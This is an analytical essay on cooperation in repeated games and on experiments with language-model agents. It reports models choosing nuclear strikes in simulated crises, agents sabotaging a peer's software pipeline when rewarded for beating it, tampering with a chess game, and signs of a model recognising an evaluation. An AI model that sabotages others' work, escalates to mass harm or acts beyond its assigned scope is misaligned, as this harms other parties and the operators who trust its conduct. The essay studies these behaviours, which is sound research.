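Suppose A and B play ten rounds and both know it. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a handout from Northwestern University, solves the game by backward induction, which means working from the last round to the first:

1. In round 10 there is no later round to protect, so both players defect.
2. In round 9, both know that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating earns no reward and defecting brings no extra punishment, so both defect.
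3. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1.

Each player earns 10 points instead of 30. Both would still defect throughout a thousand-round game, as long as they knew which round was the last. O'Neill used the same method on the dollar auction, where a known last bid prevented a fight, whereas a known last round guarantees mutual defection here.

The argument holds only if each player is certain that the other will follow it. If A suspects that B might copy A's previous move, A has a reason to cooperate in the early rounds, and B has a reason to encourage the suspicion. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that a small doubt of this kind can sustain cooperation until the last few rounds.

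Changing the definition of equilibrium can also sustain cooperation. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player follows a rule of retaliation with the same probability in every round, so they cannot plan to defect only at the end. Cooperation then survives in a game of H rounds if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R), where T is the score for defecting against a cooperator, R the score when both cooperate and P the score when both defect. With the payoffs above, three rounds are enough. But a capable agent that can count rounds has no obvious reason to accept that restriction.

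### When the end is uncertain

Now suppose the game continues with probability δ after every round. No round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point.

Let both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". If both keep cooperating, each expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

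δ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. At δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3, because the game will probably end before the other player can retaliate.

A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, both do best by defecting, however long the game lasts.

### How rivalry changes the condition

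The standard condition assumes that each player cares only about its own score. The extension below takes only a few lines of algebra and does not come from any of the studies discussed in this section. It assumes that each player values its own score minus w times the other's.

| | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect against a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
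| Both defect | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cooperate with a defector | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| **Smallest δ that supports cooperation** | **0.5** | **0.78** | **1** |

A player who defects gains 2 + 3w immediately and loses 2 − 2w in each later round. Rivalry therefore increases the temptation and weakens the punishment. Cooperation is worth keeping up when the expected later losses are at least as large as the gain, which gives

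δ ≥ (2 + 3w)/(4 + w).

The game has to last two rounds on average at w = 0, 4.5 at w = 0.5, and about 25 at w = 0.9. At w = 1 the condition requires δ = 1, which no game with any chance of ending can satisfy.

The figures for lower values of w depend on the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the result at w = 1 does not. Two players who care only about relative score are tied whether they both cooperate or both defect, so a punishment that lowers both scores equally deters neither of them. A harsher strategy than grim trigger would not help, because a player who keeps defecting can always secure the mutual-defection score.

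An open end therefore supports restraint only if the agents care about more than their relative position. If either agent cares only about relative position, the two cannot cooperate in every round, because the condition must hold for both. The alternative theory for games with a known end leads to a similar result. It requires three rounds at w = 0 and eight at w = 0.5, and at w = 1 no number of rounds is enough.

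*Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes using deposits to restore cooperation in games with a known end. In the simplest case, a player who defects in the last round loses a deposit. A deposit of just over 2 points removes the temptation to defect at w = 0, and one of just over 5 removes it at w = 1. Unlike retaliation, this works on a purely relative agent because the penalty falls only on the defector and puts it behind.

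### The same experiment with people and language models

Longer games give players more rounds to build trust, so an experiment has to separate the effect of an uncertain end from that of length. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had some participants play exactly one, two or four rounds. Others played games with a random end that lasted one, two or four rounds on average. He paid participants in proportion to their points.

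In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated the experiment with six language models. The table shows how often people and models cooperated.

| Number of rounds, exact or average | People, known end | People, uncertain end | Models, known end | Models, uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

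The uncertain end nearly tripled cooperation among people in the two-round games and raised it by three-quarters in the four-round games. People already cooperated more in the first round when the end was uncertain. In the last round of the games with a known end, they cooperated about as rarely as people who played only once.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. By the same calculation as above, one requires δ to be at least 0.45 and the other at least 0.54. At δ = 0.5, both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes with the first set and in fewer than 3% with the second. Even this small change in the payoffs had the predicted effect, though 19% is still far from general cooperation.

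A game with a zero chance of continuing is the same as a one-round game, yet on average the six models cooperated twice as often when the prompt described it in terms of continuing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5% to 100%. Raising the chance of a further round from 50% to 75% made no difference on average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to the mention of future rounds rather than to their probability. However, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 defected at least 90% of the time in every condition. Newer models have replaced all six, but the experiment is a good reason to test several wordings before attributing a change in behaviour to an endpoint.

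### Experience and prizes

People need practice before the uncertain end has its full effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Using the payoffs from Roth and Murnighan's (1978) experiment, they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game at two values of δ, the probability that the game continues after each round. In a participant's first game, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation only from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%. Their experiment in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) found that people cooperate less as they gain experience where theory rules cooperation out.

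The evidence on games with a known end is less settled. Dal Bó's participants started with cooperation rates above 20% and learned to defect. But Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write that after more than half a century of research, the evidence on whether experience reduces cooperation is inconclusive. They also find that the payoffs and the number of rounds affect how much people cooperate at the start, although backward induction predicts defection regardless of either.

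Roth and Murnighan's original experiment also accidentally provides some evidence about rivalry. They gave a prize to the best player instead of paying everyone in proportion to their points, which Dal Bó says made the task a constant-sum game. Cooperation in the first round was 19%, 30% and 36% as δ rose from 0.105 to 0.5 and 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate 49%, 55% and 62% for people playing their first game with ordinary payments. The prize may therefore have reduced cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points.

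The comparison is imperfect, though, because the participants also played against a programmed strategy instead of another person. A prize for the best player is also slightly different from w = 1. Someone competing with the whole room can get ahead of everyone else by cooperating with one partner, so a relative objective allows more cooperation when the partner is not the main rival.

### Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments

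Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). Most started with two copies each of ten programmed strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model, for 24 agents in total. Every agent played every other agent, which took 276 matches. Successful strategies then received more copies and unsuccessful ones fewer, and the process ran for five phases. The last tournament put three language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, against a program that estimates its opponent's strategy and a player that moves at random.

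Before each move, a model received a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after that round. The prompt also included instructions to maximise total score and to explain the reasoning before choosing. The models made 31,949 decisions across the seven tournaments.

These instructions correspond to w = 0. The tournament itself rewarded relative success, because the number of copies a strategy received depended on the square of its score divided by the average. The researchers also varied the chance of the game ending. The table compares the formula with how often the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

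| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Highest w that allows cooperation | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.76 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | none | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the formula at w = 0, since it mostly cooperated when δ was above 0.5 and almost always defected when δ was below 0.5. OpenAI's model cooperated in all three conditions, even when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round and the model had no selfish reason to cooperate. To prefer cooperating in a single round, it would have had to count at least two-thirds of the other player's points as its own.

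At a 75% chance of ending, about three-quarters of all rounds are first rounds, in which the opponent has not yet done anything to retaliate against. The rise in OpenAI's figure from 87% to 96% therefore doesn't mean that it became more generous as matches got shorter.

The models' explanations suggest why the two differed. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a 10% sample of the explanations. Gemini mentioned the horizon in 65% of its sampled explanations when the chance of ending was 10%, and in 98.6% when it was 75%. For OpenAI's model, the share fell from 58% to 30%, but the 30% is only three explanations out of ten, because the tournament had eliminated the model so early. The paper's overall totals for both models are also higher than these breakdowns allow, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

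Noticing the short horizon did not always lead a model to defect. In one explanation, OpenAI's model noted the 75% chance of ending and still cooperated to build trust. In the same tournament, Gemini cooperated in only one of the sampled explanations that mentioned time, after miscalculating the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.3. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the written reasoning guides the decision. That is plausible, since cooperating made sense given the mistake, but one example can't establish it.

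OpenAI's model had died out by the third phase of the 75% tournament. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a programmed strategy that defects first and then repeats its opponent's last move. These agents must have earned only about 1 point a round from each other, a third of what they could have earned by cooperating. Gemini had followed its instructions sensibly, and the selection rule then filled the tournament with defectors.

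### Newer models and a horizon in the prompt

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on games that included the same prisoner's dilemma, with ten announced rounds. Backward induction predicts no cooperation. Across the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate started at 87%, stayed above 54% until round 9 and dropped to zero in round 10. This pattern shows a clear deadline effect and resembles the cooperation that Kreps and colleagues predicted when players care about their reputation. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

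Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, whereas people usually cooperate 10–20% of the time. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake. Its decline from nearly 100% in round 1 may have little to do with the deadline. The model cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and under 5% after a defection, and it faced several programmed strategies that defect. If about 60% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, those two rates alone would produce the 57%. The newest models also played each combination only once. Affonso did not run the planned versions with different goals at scale, so the data can't show how a model would play if told to beat its opponent.

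Cooperation may not collapse in late rounds if the end isn't announced. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds with the same payoffs and saw the current round number but not the total. They could also send each other messages. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The first version of the paper mistakenly used backward induction as the benchmark for this result. The second version corrected this, since the models didn't know which round was last.

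*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) compares the two kinds of ending more directly. Its agents decide whether to help others and can publicly gossip about who has helped. The researchers cut the games without a stated end to the same length as the finite ones. With gossip, every model cooperated at least some of the time in the games without a stated end. In the finite games, only some of the chat models did, at rates from 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 84% for GPT-4o mini.

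In April 2026, Yao, Chen and Zhang, in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, varied the horizon in the prompt, using Gemini Pro in two market games instead of a prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt told agents to maximise their profit for the current round and ignore the future, they settled on the selfish equilibrium. When it asked for total profit over several rounds, the agents recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions slowly. When it didn't mention the number of rounds, their behaviour was unstable and depended heavily on the model.

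Agents in the resource-sharing game cooperated most clearly when their prompt also included an explanation of how both sides could gain from lower bids and an instruction to punish exploitation, so their cooperation can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone.

In one of the market games, each of two agents chooses a quantity x and earns x × (15 − total quantity). Selfish play leads both to choose 5 and earn 25, while restraint leads them to choose 3.75 and earn about 28. The agents reached 3.75 by round 5. In a ten-round game, one of them moved to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 the researchers observed 5.25, the selfish best response to 4.5.

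Yao and colleagues describe the agents' behavior with a number θ, the weight an agent appears to put on the other's profit, which is the rivalry weight with its sign reversed. It rose to 1 while the agents cooperated, then fell to 0.6 in round 9 and 0 in round 10. A selfish agent that expected retaliation would have produced the same values of θ, even though its actual rivalry weight was 0 throughout, so these values don't show that the agents cared about each other's profits until the game was nearly over.

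## Simulated nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In the market game, one agent raised its output a little because the last round was approaching. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who also co-wrote the paper on the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, reported a much larger deadline effect in February 2026. In his paper *AI Arms and Influence*, three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played cautiously and lost when there was no stated deadline, but used nuclear weapons and usually won when there was one.

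### How the games worked

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Every turn had three steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match.
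3. The simulation revealed both actions at once. Territory moved towards the side that had acted more aggressively, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two actions.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Complete surrender counted as −95, a return to pre-crisis positions as 0, a limited nuclear strike as 450 and strategic nuclear war as 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not these numbers. A side that got five points ahead on territory won immediately, which Payne calls a knockout. Once an action reached the nuclear part of the ladder, there was a 5–15% chance of an accident that pushed it up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

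Nine games had no stated deadline, although the models were told that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory would win.

The models wrote out their reasoning as they played. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* reports that this reasoning was, in total, about three times as long as the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

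### Results

In each cell, the first figure is for games without a stated deadline and the second is for games with one. The win figures exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Median peak action | Average action | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 175 → 900 | 78 → 200 | 0 of 4 → 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 850 in both | 187 → 198 | 6 of 6 → 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | varied widely | 183 → 180 | 1 of 4 → 3 of 8 |

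GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

Claude behaved much the same in both conditions. It often threatened to destroy cities (850 on the ladder) but never started a strategic nuclear war. Its win rate fell mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently under a deadline. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline, while its record against Gemini fell only from 3–0 to 2–1. The fall in Claude's win rate and the rise in GPT-5.2's therefore largely reflect the same games.

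Gemini was unpredictable throughout. It won some games with conventional forces alone, but in another it chose strategic nuclear war on turn 4, the only time any model did so deliberately.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

The simulation gives territory to whichever side acts more aggressively, so a cautious player can hardly win against an opponent that keeps escalating. The win rates therefore don't show that restraint is a bad strategy in general.

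### Why a deadline might lead to escalation

Payne argues that restraint makes sense when there is always another turn, because a side that is behind may still recover. A side that is about to lose for good has little reason to hold back. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

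A deadline could lead a side that is behind to strike. Suppose that side values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a nuclear catastrophe at −4. If a strike has a 60% chance of victory, a 30% chance of defeat and a 10% chance of catastrophe, it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If holding back leaves a 30% chance of winning later, it is worth 0.3, so the side holds back. On the last turn, the side has no chance to recover, so holding back is worth 0 and it strikes.

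The result depends on how bad the catastrophe and defeat are. If the catastrophe is worth −10 instead of −4, a strike is worth −0.4, and the side holds back even on the last turn. If defeat is as bad as the catastrophe, at −4, a strike is worth −1.0 and holding back with turns left is worth −2.5. The side then strikes early, but not because of the deadline.

The last turn also removes the threat of retaliation, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and players no longer have a reason to protect a reputation for restraint. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often signalled stronger action than it took, and on turn 19 of 20 Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

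Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition. Even under a deadline, the model never chose the highest option on the escalation ladder, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the training caused this behavior.

### The deadlines came with different scenarios

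Payne used different scenarios for the games with a deadline and the games without one. The table gives GPT-5.2's peak action in each scenario and some of what Payne told the models.

| Scenario | Stated deadline | What the models were told | GPT-5.2's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies will defect if you look weak | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | A rising power is challenging a declining one | 175–450 |
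| Resource race | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the deadline gets all the minerals | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Losing this territory would weaken your alliances | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means the end of your nation's independence | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | The side that hesitates faces annihilation | 950–1,000 |

Three of the four deadline scenarios also steered the models towards nuclear weapons. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told them that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the regime-survival scenario, he said they had to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. In the standoff, he told one side it was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence.

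Payne concedes in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the scenario, but argues that GPT-5.2's behaviour was too consistent for the scenarios to explain. The resource race partly supports him, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both games even though the instructions do not mention nuclear weapons or national survival. But the instructions do include a winner-takes-all rule, which the scenarios without a deadline lack.

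His explanation fits the first-strike scenario much less well. One game ended on turn 5 of 15, and Gemini chose strategic war on turn 4 of another. Neither side was about to run out of turns, so the warning of imminent annihilation is a more likely cause than the deadline. Six of the twelve deadline games ended more than two turns early.

Some details in the paper may allow a cleaner comparison. Payne writes that in early first-strike rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though he had told it that survival required striking first. Two footnotes also mention a resource-scenario game without a deadline, in which GPT-5.2 was still trying to avoid nuclear use on turn 40. If these details are right, GPT-5.2 behaved in opposite ways in the same scenarios depending on whether Payne enforced the deadline, which would be the study's best evidence for a deadline effect. But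 his list of games without a deadline includes only the alliance and power-transition scenarios, so it is unclear what the models in the first-strike and resource games knew about time limits.

### Games without a deadline still had an end

The nine games without a stated deadline were still finite contests, because the models knew about the 40-turn limit and a five-point lead won the game outright. Eight of the nine ended in a knockout, according to the paper's table. The study therefore compares a near, heavily emphasised endpoint with a distant one, not with open-ended rivalry.

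One of the games without a stated deadline may even show a deadline effect. On turn 40, Claude was losing badly to GPT-5.2. It signalled an action of 175 and then took one of 850. Claude won all its games against GPT-5.2 in this condition, so it apparently won this one on the last possible turn. But the part of its reasoning that Payne quotes doesn't mention the turn limit.

GPT-5.2 did nothing similar when it played against itself. That game also lasted 40 turns, and neither side went above 125, even though one finished slightly behind. A known last turn was not enough to cause escalation here. The models may also need to know that their position on that turn decides something important, as Payne told them in the resource race.

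### Small samples, accidents and inconsistent counts

GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline, but three of them were against Claude, which had the best overall record. If its six wins had been spread at random across its twelve games against other models, the chance of none falling in those four would have been about 3%. The change in escalation is harder to attribute to luck, because GPT-5.2's peaks ranged from 125 to 450 without a deadline and from 450 to 1,000 with one.

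Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars came from the accident rule. It chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and accidents raised both to 1,000. If we replace those results with the actions it chose, its median peak under a deadline falls from 900 to about 790, still far above 175. But the accidents happened on the final turns of two games that it won, so they may have contributed to its win rate.

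The paper's counts don't always agree:

- The text says that 86% of games ended in a knockout, which is 18 of 21. The table gives 8 of 9 without a deadline and 11 of 12 with one, which makes 19, or 90%.
- The text also says that every game had a decisive winner, but the appendix describes GPT-5.2's game against itself as a stalemate.
- One footnote says that Claude beat GPT-5.2 in a standoff with a deadline, although the tables give GPT-5.2 both of its standoff games. If the footnote is right, GPT-5.2's win rate under a deadline falls from 75% to 63%.
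- The appendix reports 12 comeback victories, or 35% of games, while a table gives 8 of 21, or 38%. Twelve would be 35% of 34 games, so the first figure may come from a different set of games.

The 95% figure in news coverage also needs care, because it has been used for more than one outcome. A King's College London press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, uses it for games in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Payne gives 95% both for games in which the two sides signalled nuclear use and for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Both of Payne's figures can be correct, since each could describe 20 of the 21 games.

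These discrepancies don't reverse the main result, but they are a good reason not to rely on exact percentages. Payne has published his code and results, so other researchers can check the counts.

### Newer models on the last turn

Payne's explanation predicts that a model will escalate on the last turn if it is losing but not if it is winning. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran an experiment that can test this prediction. Nine models advised a country in the tenth and final round of a crisis. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent kept the last round fixed and varied whether the country was losing, level or winning. The table shows how often five of the models launched when the prompt was in English, with 30 runs for each figure.

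| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly as Payne's explanation predicts. GPT-5.2, the model that inspired the explanation, launched every time, even when it was comfortably ahead, so desperation cannot be the reason, at least in this experiment. It may have launched because doing so removed the last bit of uncertainty about winning and Touchent's prompt attached no penalty to it. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that the country's leadership expected it to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics.

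The models made all of these decisions in the final round, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have held back with more rounds to go. Launch rates also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Touchent gave Opus the same losing position in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 90% to 43%. For Sonnet in a winning position, adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

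Sonnet's runs suggest that moral reasoning might restrain a model on the last turn. When Sonnet was winning and the prompt was in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral language, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent warns that this doesn't establish cause and effect. Still, a model that gives weight to the victims has a reason to hold back even at the deadline.

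Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested a difference closer to the one between Payne's scenarios. They gave 76 crisis scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2. In some versions, they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. These additions made three models more likely to choose a nuclear threat or strike. Wording like that used in Payne's deadline scenarios can therefore increase escalation by itself, though not in every model.

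Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. GPT-5.2 played each of Payne's deadline scenarios just twice, so another pair of games might have gone quite differently.

### Every game was a contest

The rivalry was the same in all 21 games, since one side always lost whatever territory the other gained. Payne's experiment therefore can't show how much of the escalation came from having a rival. A model with no rival might also take desperate risks on turn 14 if it had to finish building a dam by turn 15.

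League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, come closer to varying the goal in a small experiment, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. At first the players set their own aims and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

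This suggests that a competitive instruction can cause escalation without a new deadline. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they point out that their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. "On its own terms" is also not a purely relative objective, because a state could want a piece of land without caring how its rival fares.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give a different explanation. They argue that the texts models learn from contain a great deal about threats and resolve, but much less about how to end a war or accept defeat. This could help explain why Payne's models never made concessions, but not why GPT-5.2's behavior changed between conditions, since its training was the same in both. Panda and Reddie also caution that such games are evidence about language models rather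 than about how human leaders would behave in a crisis.

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, comparing free moves with moves chosen from a menu, and self-chosen goals with assigned ones. Researchers could use the same approach to separate the effect of rivalry from that of the endpoint. They could tell some players to hold a fixed amount of territory and others to hold more than their rival, and run both versions with a stated deadline and with a random end.

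## Agents paid on their own result or on beating a peer

Payne varied the deadline in nuclear crises between rivals. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) instead kept the deadline fixed and varied whether the agents were rivals. Two AI agents each had to prepare a software release before the same deadline, and each could ruin the other's work. They did so far more often when their reward depended on beating each other than when it depended on their own results.

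### How the release task worked

Before a company releases new software, a series of automated jobs builds and tests it. In Kanchi's simulation, each of two agents had to get its own series, called a pipeline, to pass by round 12. The pipelines shared a limited pool of machines, which took jobs in the order they joined the queue. The agents were copies of the same model, working in separate conversations.

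Each agent had written instructions identifying its own pipeline, but the software let it act on both. Either agent could cancel the other's jobs, which made that pipeline fail, or restart the other's pipeline, which erased its progress and lost its place in the queue. The victim's score then fell from 100 to 0. The agents weren't instructed to interfere, and Kanchi's simulations of optimal play showed that an agent could finish by round 9 or 10 without doing so.

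The prompt described each agent's reward, which followed the formula

(1 − λ) × own score + λ × (50 + (own score − peer's score)/2).

An agent's reward is its own score when λ = 0, and depends only on the difference between its score and its peer's when λ = 1. In the second case, the agent gets 50 for a tie, 100 if only it finishes, and 0 if only its peer does. The rivalry weight, w = λ/(2 − λ), is also 0 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = 1, but it is only a third at λ = 0.5.

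An agent that is going to miss the deadline while its peer finishes gets nothing at λ = 0, whatever happens to the peer. At λ = 1, it gets nothing if it leaves the peer alone, but if it ruins the peer's release it gets 50, half of the maximum reward, without completing any work.

### What changed when the reward became competitive

Kanchi varied the reward, whether the prompt's list of possible actions included interfering with the peer's pipeline, and whether the prompt stated what interfering would achieve. The agents had the tool for interfering in every condition, even when the list left out that action.

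This gave eight conditions, and GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each ran 52 episodes per condition. A program used the logs to count the episodes in which one agent changed something belonging to the other. The table gives these counts out of 52.

| Interference listed? | Payoff stated? | Reward | GLM-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
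| Yes | No | Own result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Competitive | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | Own result | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | Competitive | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the prompt listed the option and stated its payoff, the competitive reward raised interference from 9 of 156 episodes to 118 of 156, and the increase was statistically significant for each of the three models. Without the stated payoff, interference rose from 0 episodes to 29, mostly because of Sonnet. The increases for GLM-5 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant after Kanchi corrected for multiple comparisons.

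The deadline was round 12 in every condition, so it cannot explain these differences. The agents also had no lead to protect after round 12. Being scored against a peer was enough to produce sabotage in a task that was about to end. This fits the earlier calculation that a competitive agent still has a reason to block its rival on the last move.

The agents' written reasoning also suggests that the reward led them to interfere. In the release task, they mentioned the reward formula or their relative standing in 88% of 396 acts of interference, and explicitly worked out the competitive arithmetic in about half.

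Agents in the own-result conditions interfered in only 9 episodes, although they had the same list of actions and the same kind of payoff information. This suggests that listing a harmful action beside its payoff, which could look like a recommendation, does not by itself explain the interference in the other conditions. In some of the nine episodes, the agents may have interfered to free up machines for their own jobs.

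That motive was clearer in a second simulation, in which two security analysts each had to resolve an incident and needed the same escalation slot. In 43 of 44 acts of interference, the interfering agent was blocked from the slot at the time. An agent with w = 0 could have the same reason to interfere with its peer, so a competitive reward isn't the only possible cause of sabotage.

### When nobody listed the option

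No model interfered in the release task when interference was not listed as an option, even in the 312 episodes where the agents had a competitive reward as a motive and the tool they needed. The competitive goal did not lead them to look for ways to harm their peer. In Palisade's chess experiment, by contrast, some of the reasoning models looked for ways to tamper with the game without any prompting.

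This is only partly reassuring. GLM-5 returned empty text in 28–35% of its calls in two of the conditions that didn't list the option, so some of its zeros reflect a failure to respond. In an early version of the incident task, with ten episodes per condition, Kanchi's table also shows one case in which GLM-5 interfered without the option being listed, though the accompanying text reports none. An agent working for weeks in a real company would also have many more chances to discover what its tools can do.

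### Two models that refused

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 episodes, 40 in the release task and 60 in the incident task. In 20 of the incident episodes, the prompt did not list interference as an option. In the incident task with the payoff stated, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 had each interfered in 9 of 10 episodes.

The newer models refused to interfere even though doing so would probably have raised their reward. In one explanation, Sonnet 5.5 called sabotage "a tempting shortcut" but wrote that it would harm the other participant and wasn't right. About 88% of the stated reasons concerned harm or fairness, and about 28% concerned whose work it was. These results support Thorstad's view that training can restrain a model.

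It is weaker evidence about how reliable that restraint is. A model that interferes up to a quarter of the time could still do so in none of the ten episodes in a condition. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 sometimes showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, which could have affected its choices. GPT-6 Astra did not interfere in the incident task either, but it returned no text on more than 90% of calls, and Kanchi does not count this as restraint.

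### The losing agent

Kanchi placed one agent behind at the start of every episode, and that agent didn't finish its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes, although it could have with optimal play. The results therefore come from agents with little chance of succeeding honestly, and they don't show that an agent would give up a good chance of finishing to sabotage its peer.

Interference may be rarer when an agent has to give something up to do it. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents compete for jobs that earn them energy, agents rarely chose sabotage. It took little energy but used up the agent's turn, so the agent could not attempt a job in that round. Agents were more willing to use communication selfishly, for example by asking other agents for donations.

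The experiment also can't show what a leader would do. With λ = 1, an agent that is certain to finish gets 50 points if its peer also finishes and 100 if its peer doesn't. Sabotage is therefore worth 50 points to the leader, the same as to an agent that is certain to fail. But models may not treat the two positions alike. In Touchent's English-language runs, Claude Opus 4.6 launched nuclear strikes only when it was losing.

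The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody appears to have replicated it yet. Cloud failures interrupted 50 Sonnet 4.5 episodes across this experiment and a related one, and Kanchi's software deleted the partial logs before retrying, so a few acts of interference may be missing. Kanchi disclosed this and published the code and the surviving logs. A few missing episodes could not explain a gap as large as 3 against 52. Repeating the experiment with agents that start level would be more informative than rechecking the counts.

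*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) offers some broader support for the effect of competition. It found that competitive pressure made language models behave in socially harmful ways during debates. Judges who focused on the task reduced this behaviour, and biased incentives made it worse.

### The missing combination

Kanchi did not vary the endpoint, so the experiment can't show whether a competitive reward does more harm in an open-ended rivalry than in a finite contest. We know of no published experiment on language-model agents that varies both the reward and the endpoint, although the large literatures on reinforcement learning and pricing algorithms may contain one.

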